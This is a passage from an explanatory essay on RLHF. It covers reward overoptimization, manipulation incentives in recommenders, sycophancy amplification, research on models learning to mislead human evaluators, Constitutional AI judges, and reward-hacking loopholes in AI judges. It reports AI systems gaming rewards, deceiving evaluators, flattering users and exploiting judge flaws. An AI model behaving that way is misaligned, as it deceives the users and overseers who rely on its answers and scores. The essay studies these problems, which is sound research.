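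If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, which take hardly any writing, online training improved the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. In another test, the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. Judging well then required knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training didn't help in that test, with scores of 0.354 before and 0.352 after. The paper's evidence comes from small models and mostly from one kind of task, but these two results are hard to explain if sampling is valuable in itself.

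Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In their analysis, each update makes the policy's own samples cover the good replies better, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative. A learner limited to samples from the initial policy improves more slowly.

Both explanations may be partly right, and both imply that the policy's replies affect which comparisons it learns from next but don't change the outcome of any comparison. A frozen reward model would give the ten-thousandth summary the same score even if the policy had never written the first 9,999.

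### Chess rules are fixed too

The argument for yes is too general. The derivation of $\pi^*$ doesn't depend on where the scores came from, so it can't show that reward models are special.

Even a real environment can be stationary, which means that the same action always has the same probabilities of leading to each result. The rules of chess, for example, don't change while a program learns to play, and neither does the physics in a flight simulator. In a one-step task, every reply then has a fixed average score, and the best policy multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of that average divided by $\beta$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for whole trajectories, the sequences of steps an AI agent takes during a task. (The trajectory version needs some care when chance plays a part along the way, because a policy can change its own choices but not the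 probabilities of chance events.) Korbak and colleagues trace their view to control as inference, a general framework that includes the dynamics of an environment. So a policy that acts on the world can also be a Bayesian posterior.

Suppose a clinic sends the three headache replies to patients and gives a reply 2 points if the patient books an appointment. Nobody books after the list of causes, half the patients book after the balanced reply, and all of them book after pure reassurance, perhaps because calm people find it easier to call. The average scores are 0, 1 and 2, the same as the reward model's, so the best policy at $\beta = 1$ is also the same, with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

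Then patients change, so that everyone books after the list of causes, half book after the balanced reply, and nobody books after reassurance. The clinic's scores become 2, 1 and 0, and rerunning the training at the clinic leads to about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. Rerunning it against the frozen reward model still leads to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

While patients behaved in the first way, nobody could have told the two policies apart by examining them, and both were the best match to a fixed function. The causal-path test distinguishes them even when both functions are fixed, because the clinic's score depends on a booking that the reply helped bring about, while the reward model's score doesn't depend on anything a patient does in response.

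The argument from DPO fails for a similar reason. The clinic could store its results, turn them into comparisons and train a policy on them offline. The new policy wouldn't write anything during training, yet it would learn to favour replies that got patients to book, because someone had already sent such replies to patients. Swamy and colleagues likewise note that their equivalence isn't specific to human preferences and would also hold for a reward model learned from right-or-wrong labels. Learning from records rules out any influence from the replies the new policy will write, but the records may be full of the effects of earlier ones. (Whether a model of human raters passes on effects of this kind is a separate question.)

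A defender of the original answer could say that a reward model is a fixed function *of the text*, which is true for the basic recipe. A developer could fill in a table of scores for a million replies overnight without showing any of them to a patient. To fill in the clinic's table, someone has to send out the replies and wait, and the table goes out of date when patients change. But this defense relies on the score depending only on the text, and no longer on the function being fixed.

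Chess falls somewhere in between. A computer can play every game without affecting any person or physical object. Within a game, though, an early move changes the board that later moves have to deal with, and the result depends on that board. Swamy and colleagues describe writing in similar terms, with each token as a move that changes the state. In their description, the state is only the text so far and a move can only add to it, so the final "board" that the reward model scores is the output itself.

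### Scores that rise while quality falls

If training selects replies for a high score from one network, it should pick up that network's mistakes along with its good judgments. This is common and is called overoptimization.

The three headache replies are enough to produce it. Suppose a panel of doctors grades them out of ten, giving the list of causes 2, the balanced reply 10 and pure reassurance 0. The reward model correctly ranks the balanced reply above the list but scores reassurance wrongly. The table shows the best policy as the KL penalty weakens.

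| | List of causes | Balanced | Only reassuring | KL divergence from start | Average score | Doctors' average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 4.5 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 4.3 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.8 |

The average score keeps rising, while the doctors' grade rises a little and then falls. Real policies can produce vastly more replies, including very strange ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that starts out a trillion times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its score is only about 2.8 points higher.

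Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of humans. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising while its gold score peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies withstood optimization better. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early and did not measurably improve the best trade-off between gold score and distance.

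Another early method, which Anthropic used, comes closer to real preferences. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says the company split its preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy with both. Any gap between the scores showed how far the policy was exploiting quirks of the reward model used in training. Lambert distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can also do well on new prompts by the reward model's standard, but that standard is itself faulty.

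Recent experiments still find the pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions against an AI judge with rubrics and tracked it on harder health questions from outside the training data. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a science version of the experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three AI judges from different model families as the held-out standard. Policies trained against a weak judge made large gains on that judge's scores that didn't carry over to the panel, and they exploited the judge more as training went on.

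A reward model's mistake is sometimes easy to identify. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. It proposes continually adapting the reward model as the policy changes, so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same weakness.

The amount of preference data limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement in true quality:

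$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among replies, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because a policy that stays close to the starting policy can't be much better than it. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, and the best of that many random draws is only modestly better than the average draw. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the policy moves further from the starting policy than the data supports.

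They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. One test applied the closed-form optimum by reweighting 8,192 sampled replies to each prompt by their exponentiated proxy scores. The best achievable gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by fully training a policy.

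A flawed reward model doesn't have to make the policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every reply too high by the same amount. It still ranks replies perfectly, and in the formula the extra amount cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The damage comes from errors that favour particular replies. The policy's distance from its starting point isn't a reliable warning sign of that damage. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examined a variant of training that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at KL divergences similar to those that smaller and larger policies reached without an immediate collapse.

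Overoptimization is good evidence that training follows the score where score and quality disagree. DPO also produces overoptimization, so it isn't a reliable sign that the policy has learned to manipulate something. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes on stored comparisons of summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point, and when the penalty for moving away was loose, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Those policies had no separate scorer to exploit and wrote nothing during training that could have affected anyone.

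It also happens when outputs do change something. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a reward computed from images and checked the results separately against the simulator's state. The robots succeeded at their task more often, but one specific kind of failure also became more common. The paper used the closed-form optimum to predict which outcomes training would amplify. The formula applied to the robots just as it does to a chatbot's replies, even though a robot's reward depended on how it had moved objects in the simulated scene.

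## Does a model of human raters pass on their reactions?

A frozen reward model is a function of text, but its scores depend on how earlier replies affected the people who compared them. Training that selects replies for high scores might therefore indirectly select them for their effects on people.

Researchers have worked through the same problem for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts a social media user sees next.

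### Rewarding predicted clicks

A recommender rewarded for clicks can find posts that users already want to read, or it can change the users so that their clicks are easier to get. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) were concerned about the second possibility. They point out that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

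They drew the situation as a diagram, with arrows from the post to the user's opinion and from the opinion to the clicks. They also proved that in such diagrams, a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. Their remedy is to break the chain by training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. Posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the recommender's reward. The recommender remains useful because it earns the most reward by showing posts that the model predicts the user will click.

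Replacing clicks with predicted clicks is much like replacing a live rater with a frozen reward model. If using predicted clicks removes a recommender's incentive to change its users, a policy trained against frozen scores should have no incentive to change its readers either.

### Where the predictor came from

Kenton and colleagues, whose definition of an agent underlies the adaptation test, doubt that the remedy always works. (Tom Everitt is an author of both papers.) They note that engineers often fit their model of the user to past users' clicks. If outrage had bored those users instead of hooking them, the engineers would have had a different model, and the recommender would have learned to show different posts. The way people's opinions respond to posts therefore shapes the model, and through it the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that, on this reading, the recommender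 does influence people in a goal-directed way.

The diagram in *Agent Incentives* doesn't show this dependence, and it would look the same if the engineers had built the predictor differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing else in the model affects how each variable works, apart from the decision itself.

They give a related warning about a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor only follows the estimates, so if actions started to have different effects but the estimates stayed the same, it would behave as before. The critic would adapt, because its estimates have to match the actual rewards. An analyst who left out the actor's decision could conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, even though the actor and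 critic together are.

A policy and its reward model divide the work much as an actor and a critic do, so it would be a mistake to ignore how the reward model came about. But a frozen reward model doesn't keep learning from the results of the policy's latest actions, as a critic usually does with an actor's.

### Keeping changed opinions out of the reward

Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They warned that the predictor must estimate whether the original user would click on a post, ignoring any changes that earlier posts made to the user's opinions. They suggested predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

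Suppose users click on an angry post 40 percent of the time and on a calm one 50 percent of the time. They then click on the next post 70 percent of the time after the angry post and 50 percent after the calm one. A predictor fitted to whole sessions of two posts would predict 1.1 clicks if the session opens with the angry post and 1.0 if it opens with the calm one, so the recommender would learn to make people angry. A predictor fitted to single posts would predict 0.4 and 0.5, so the recommender would learn to open with the calm post. Both predictors are fitted to real people's clicks, but the single-post predictor leaves out how the angry post changed what people did next.

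Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be one. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't run through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the designer sets the delicate part to a value that doesn't depend on the action, such as the value it would have had anyway.

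In their toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. It can still respond to where the person is, so if they end up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

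Farquhar and colleagues treat a frozen preference model as a special case in which the designer holds the user's preferences at their starting value. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had something like this in mind. The two papers may therefore agree about any particular recommender once someone specifies how its predictor was made.

A system can change people's preferences even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives, which remove the incentive, slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

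The single-post remedy is harder to apply to chatbots. Even when each prompt gets only one reply, with no earlier turns to correct for, that reply can change the rater's mind before they choose. Someone who has just read a confident explanation of tension headaches may believe that the headaches are harmless and prefer the reply for that reason. To keep this effect out of the score, developers would have to know what the rater would have chosen without being persuaded, which ordinary comparison data doesn't include.

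### A 70 percent preference

Kenton and colleagues use a single variable for how people react to recommendations, so changing it changes the reactions of both past and future users. A small example shows what happens if each group has its own variable.

Suppose raters compare a confident reply with a cautious one, and 70 percent prefer the confident one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model fits these choices best when the gap between the scores is

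$$r(\text{confident}) - r(\text{cautious}) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

If the starting policy gives the two replies equally often, the best policy under the training objective favours the confident one by odds of $e^{0.85/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 7 to 3, so the policy gives the confident reply 70 percent of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred it. At $\beta = 0.25$ the odds are about 30 to 1, so the policy gives the confident reply about 97 percent of the time, even though three raters in ten didn't prefer it.

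The table shows how often the best policy gives the confident reply if people's reactions are different before or after the freeze.

| Recorded raters who preferred confidence | People who prefer it after the freeze | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Only raters whose choices developers recorded affect the policy, so training passes the adaptation test for them. It fails that test for people who are around while the policy trains, unless developers refit the reward model on new ratings. It still fails the causal-path test for both groups.

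A pilot who trains only in a flight simulator is in a similar position. If engineers based the simulator on wind tunnel measurements, the pilot's habits will suit real air, even though the pilot never flew in it during training. If the air in the tunnel had behaved differently, the pilot would have learned different habits.

This limits what a policy can learn about people from a frozen reward model. If a persuasive trick worked on the recorded raters, training can make it more common, and it will probably work on readers who resemble those raters. But training can't test whether a new trick works, because nobody reacts to the attempt. The new trick will score well only if the network generalizes to it from the recorded choices, and the network may just as easily give a high score to something that would persuade no one.

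### Judging outcomes by reading about them

It also matters whether raters react to a suggestion's actual consequences or to their own predictions of them. If a chatbot suggests something harmful, raters read the suggestion and work out that it would be harmful, without trying it and getting hurt. In *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled contrasts this with training in which reality or a simulation determines the consequences, which may include some that a person would have missed.

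In 2024 tailcalled put the idea into a formula. Let $h$ be a rater with a prompt $x$, and let $\omega$ be an outcome that the rater expects after reading the reply $y$. With the symbols changed to match those used so far, training on raters' choices looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(h,x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim h(y)}\big[U_h(\omega)\big]$$

Here $h(y)$ gives the probabilities of outcomes as the rater understands them, and $U_h$ measures how much the rater would like each one.

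Suppose a rater thinks that a person who gets the reassuring headache reply has a 95 percent chance of being fine, which the rater values at 10, and a 5 percent chance of missing a serious illness, valued at −50. The reply is then worth 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 to the rater, more than a blunt reply worth 6. If the true chance of missing an illness is 20 percent, the reassuring reply is worth −2 by the rater's standards. It still scores higher than the blunt reply because the true chance doesn't appear in the formula.

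tailcalled concludes that this kind of training favours deception but not power-seeking, which here means pursuing resources or control that the developers never meant the model to have. Bad financial advice that looks profitable can earn a good rating if it fools the rater for as long as the rating takes, even if it loses money later. A plan to gain power is more complicated, and a model is extremely unlikely to come up with all of it by chance. Training would have to reward partial progress, but raters who recognize such a plan won't reward it. They also don't carry out complicated instructions they don't understand and then rate the results.

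One reader objected that RLHF usually gets its scores from a reward model, which may generalize wrongly from the raters' choices. tailcalled replied that this extra step blurs out more of the causal structure of reality, and so strengthens the argument. This seems right about real outcomes, since a frozen reward model isn't updated when advice fails. It is less clear that the extra step favours deception. A reward model makes some mistakes that no human would, such as rewarding needless apologies, and a policy that exploits them will produce strange text more often than convincing lies.

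Other readers questioned the conclusion about power-seeking. One imagined a system that could think privately for six hours before answering, with a hidden scratchpad and a copy of the internet. Such a system might succeed at a harmful plan on its first attempt, leaving raters no earlier attempt to reject. tailcalled answered that training is more likely to find one of the many ways to score well without being a competent power-seeker. Raters' mistakes follow regular patterns, which provide plenty of evidence to guide training.

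Another reader argued that training reinforces the algorithms inside a network that produce good replies, not just the replies. An honest algorithm and one that perfectly imitates it give the same replies, so training doesn't change their relative odds. tailcalled accepted that RLHF might fail to remove power-seeking that came from somewhere else, and claimed only that RLHF doesn't favour it.

A further objection was that developers will eventually have to train on outputs too complex for people to judge, scoring them by outcomes in a simulation. tailcalled agreed. This is a large concession, because it limits the argument to the part of training where people, or models of people, supply the scores.

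### How a preference for agreement spreads

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a natural place to look for raters' reactions in a trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training should increase it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the notation used so far, the best policy changes the rate of agreement by

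$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)$$

If the starting policy's agreeing replies tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other replies, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common. If the covariance is negative, training makes agreement less common.

When the KL penalty is strong, only average scores matter, and agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrective ones. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the starting policy's replies agree with the user and half correct the user. Of the agreeing replies, 95 percent score 0 and 5 percent score 5, for an average of 0.25, while every corrective reply scores 1. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 5$, the rate of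 agreement falls from 50 to 47 percent, but at $\beta = 1$ it rises to 75 percent.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in average scores back to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing and a corrective reply, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average these over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, agreeing replies get the higher average score if and only if the average log-odds is positive. If 70 percent of raters preferred the agreeing reply in every pair, the average log-odds would be 0.85, the same as the score gap in the earlier example.

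Even if raters prefer agreement most of the time, the average log-odds can favour correction. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing replies with the same corrective reply. For nine of them, 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing reply, but the tenth is so bad that only 1 percent do. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is then about −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

A rater might prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, since that person is especially likely to hold the false belief. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

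To see how common the gap is, they took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrective ones and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

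This is good evidence that a scorer's preference for agreement can spread to a policy's output without anyone there to enjoy it, but weaker evidence about where the preference came from. The experiments measured the reward models' scores, not the raters' choices behind them, so the link to the original raters depends on the theory and earlier studies.

Raters can't explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from five families, including base models, which have no training on human preferences. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Every base model gave some weight to such claims, and a professor's claim had a larger effect than one from an unreliable source.

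Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user answered "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every model with further training dropped its answer more often than its base model did. Some of these models had so far been trained only to imitate sample answers, so optimizing preference scores can't be the only cause, though raters' preference for agreement may strengthen the habit.

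### Convincing people the policy never met

If a reward model passes on raters' weaknesses, a policy trained against it should be able to exploit those weaknesses in people it has never dealt with. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished between whether an answer was correct, whether a person with limited time would think it correct, and the automatic reward that stood in for that person during training. The policy received only the automatic reward, so anything it learned that fooled people had to carry over from training on that reward.

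In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues ran the experiment twice, training the model against a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained to imitate people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to prompts the users write. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer.

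Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points after training with the task-specific reward model and by 9.4 points with the general one, but the models' answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the general one. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

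*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) undermines these results by identifying major bugs in the code. According to a version of the critique posted online, the software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. Given such examples, a policy can't raise its score by being right more often, so it isn't surprising if it becomes more persuasive.

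Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. With a newer language model and some small changes for realism, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model still learned little useful. When they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They describe their evidence as "not comprehensive" because they tested only one of the original settings. They also stress that their evidence concerns feedback from annotators, not users. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* reports much worse behaviour when training optimizes users' feedback.

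Wen and colleagues also ran a programming task, in which evaluators' rate of accepting wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. Chandna and colleagues criticize the set-up but didn't rerun it. Even if the result holds, it doesn't show that a learned reward model passed on evaluators' reactions, because the experiment had no learned reward model. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, to imitate evaluators in a pilot study who had checked programs with a few simple tests.

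## What do AI judges and constitutions select for?

A reward model can reflect people's reactions only if people compared the replies it was trained on. Developers often have a language model compare them instead, and its verdicts reflect what it had already learned, mostly from text.

Anthropic used this approach to make a chatbot less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant without human labels marking replies as harmful. Human guidance about harm came instead from a constitution of short principles and a few worked examples.

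### Critique, revision and comparison

The method starts with a model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. The model receives a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for doing so. The software then adds a request to point out what is harmful about the reply, and the model writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, the software adds a request to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking.

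Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then trained a new model to imitate the revised replies. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. But the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well without them.

This imitation stage involves no scoring. In the next stage, the new model writes two replies to each prompt. A separate language model, the judge, receives the conversation, one principle and the two replies, labelled A and B. Under one of the principles, the judge should choose the less harmful reply, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" become the label for that pair.

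Bai and colleagues mixed about 183,000 of these comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted a reward model to all of them, and trained the policy against it as in ordinary RLHF. The original judge therefore shaped the reward model beforehand, as human raters do, and never scored the policy's replies during reinforcement learning.

The usual loss can use the judge's probability in place of a recorded choice. Suppose the judge gives the blunt headache reply a 90 percent chance of being better under a principle about medical caution, but only 40 percent under one about friendliness. If the software draws each principle half the time, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts 65 percent, which puts the blunt reply ahead by $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ points. The blunt reply would lead by 2.2 points under the caution principle alone and trail by 0.41 under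 the friendliness principle alone.

Bai and colleagues also tried letting the judge reason step by step before answering. Its probabilities then tended to be close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. The team therefore forced every label into the range from 40 to 60 percent, so the judge still decided which reply was better but its confidence had little effect. A label of 99 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 points, and one of 60 percent to a gap of only 0.41. If two replies start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.25, this change lowers the optimal policy's odds of giving the preferred reply over the other from about 96 million to 1 to about 5 to 1.

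### Constitutions and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, though a very different one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for its model in detail and lists several Claude models among its authors. According to Anthropic, the older constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one also gives reasons for its principles. The company uses it at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including replies that fit the document and rankings of possible replies. Developers fit reward models to rankings like these, so this part may resemble the comparison stage of 2022, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe how the rankings enter training.

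A method similar to critique and revision is also still in use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, built a set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts an answer, reviews the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to fit that section better. They then tested models trained on these conversations in fictional scenarios where the models could act unethically, such as by blackmailing someone. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the rate of misbehaviour 19-fold, to 19 percent.

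An earlier attempt by the same team used scorers to pick out good examples and was less successful. When a prompted AI judge did the filtering, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering by scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in such a setting.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method seems to extend this kind of AI feedback to models that reason before they answer, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

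Rubrics can also be based on general principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes these principles as determining which criteria are plausible, and the rubric for a prompt as one sample from that range. It treats reward hacking as a policy overfitting to a single brittle rubric.

This kind of grading has become cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) used a commercial Google model's scores as the reward on prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, and 50 training steps cost about $12 in judging fees. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced a judge that writes out its verdicts with a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter network and a small linear classifier trained to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion. Training against this scorer raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training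 against a conventional 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594, and the grading took more than ten times as long.

The process can involve almost no people. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), AI models helped build a rubric from a constitution, wrote questions and candidate replies, scored the replies, and evaluated the trained model's behaviour.

### What "less harmful" depends on

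The phrase "choose the less harmful reply" refers to harm to people. But no one has been harmed when the judge applies it, and the judge can base its choice only on the two replies, the principle and its own parameters.

Those parameters do contain a lot of information about harm. According to *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, the 2022 method succeeded because the language model had learned to recognize descriptions of harm and crime by imitating human text, and training then used that ability as a model of consequences. In terms of tailcalled's formula for human raters, a constitutional judge supplies the expectations about outcomes, and the principle roughly specifies which outcomes it should prefer.

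Suppose one of the headache replies recommends a brand of painkiller that the manufacturer recalled last week because of contamination. The reply is now dangerous, but a judge whose training ended last year will grade it the same as before. Rerunning the policy's training with that judge would produce the same policy, so the policy fails the adaptation test for this harm. It would pass only if someone wrote about the contamination and a developer trained a new judge on what they wrote. It also fails the causal-path test, because no patient's reaction to the tablets affects the score.

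Rewording a principle can change the policy without changing how harmful any given reply is. Bai and colleagues saw something like this. When they trained for too long, the assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests or added stock phrases to its answers, telling people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage preachy or excessive reactions, which seemed to help, though they judged this by reading samples and didn't measure it.

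A principle based on what a polite and friendly person would say is partly about tone, and caring words can easily make a text look harmless. The AI judge may well have learned a lot about actual harm too, but training rewards whichever features of the text affect its verdict, and some of them have little to do with consequences.

### Judges that search or run code

A judge with a search tool could find the recall notice and mark down the reply that recommends the tablets. Policies trained against that judge would stop recommending them, so training would now pass the adaptation test, at least for harms that someone has reported online.

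It would still fail the causal-path test, because the reply didn't cause the recall. The judge looks up a fact that was already there, much as a teacher might check a pupil's essay against an encyclopedia. A searching judge therefore makes the score depend on the world without making it depend on the reply's effects on the world. This is a real gain in accuracy, and it gives the policy no new reason to change anything outside the text. (A reply can influence which pages the judge reads, for example by citing one. That is still only an influence on the judge, unless the policy can also edit the page.)

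The case is different when the judge runs code. Suppose a user who has kept a headache diary wants a short program that counts the bad days, and the judge runs the program on a sample diary and grades the output. The reply has then caused an event that the score depends on, since the same text would get a different grade if the program were blocked from running. This arrangement therefore passes the causal-path test, although the "world" it acts on may be a temporary folder that the software deletes a second later. It leaves a lasting state only if something in the folder survives to affect later scoring.

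Many AI judges that appear to check facts only read the reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge to apply rubrics containing both "verifiable" and "fuzzy" criteria. For a verifiable criterion, the judge must extract a particular value from the reply, and for a fuzzy one it estimates how much credit the reply deserves. Its training target is the median credit that several leading AI models gave the same replies. This should make the judge more consistent, but a value that is easy to extract from a reply can still be false.

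### Which loopholes a policy finds

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. Bias is the more serious problem for training, because if a judge accepts one type of wrong answer nearly every time, a policy can learn to produce that type. A judge that accepts a random 5 percent of wrong answers gives no type an advantage over the others.

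Some AI judges have crude biases. A judge that checks mathematics may accept a single punctuation mark as a reply, even when it has been given the correct answer. Researchers had already catalogued many such flaws before Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which of them a policy would learn to exploit.

A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The study tracked 14 patterns of degenerate answer, including meaningless symbols, random characters, opening lines of argument that lead nowhere, unsupported claims of correctness, and text made to look like a system message.

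Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates to get what they call a pattern's exposure:

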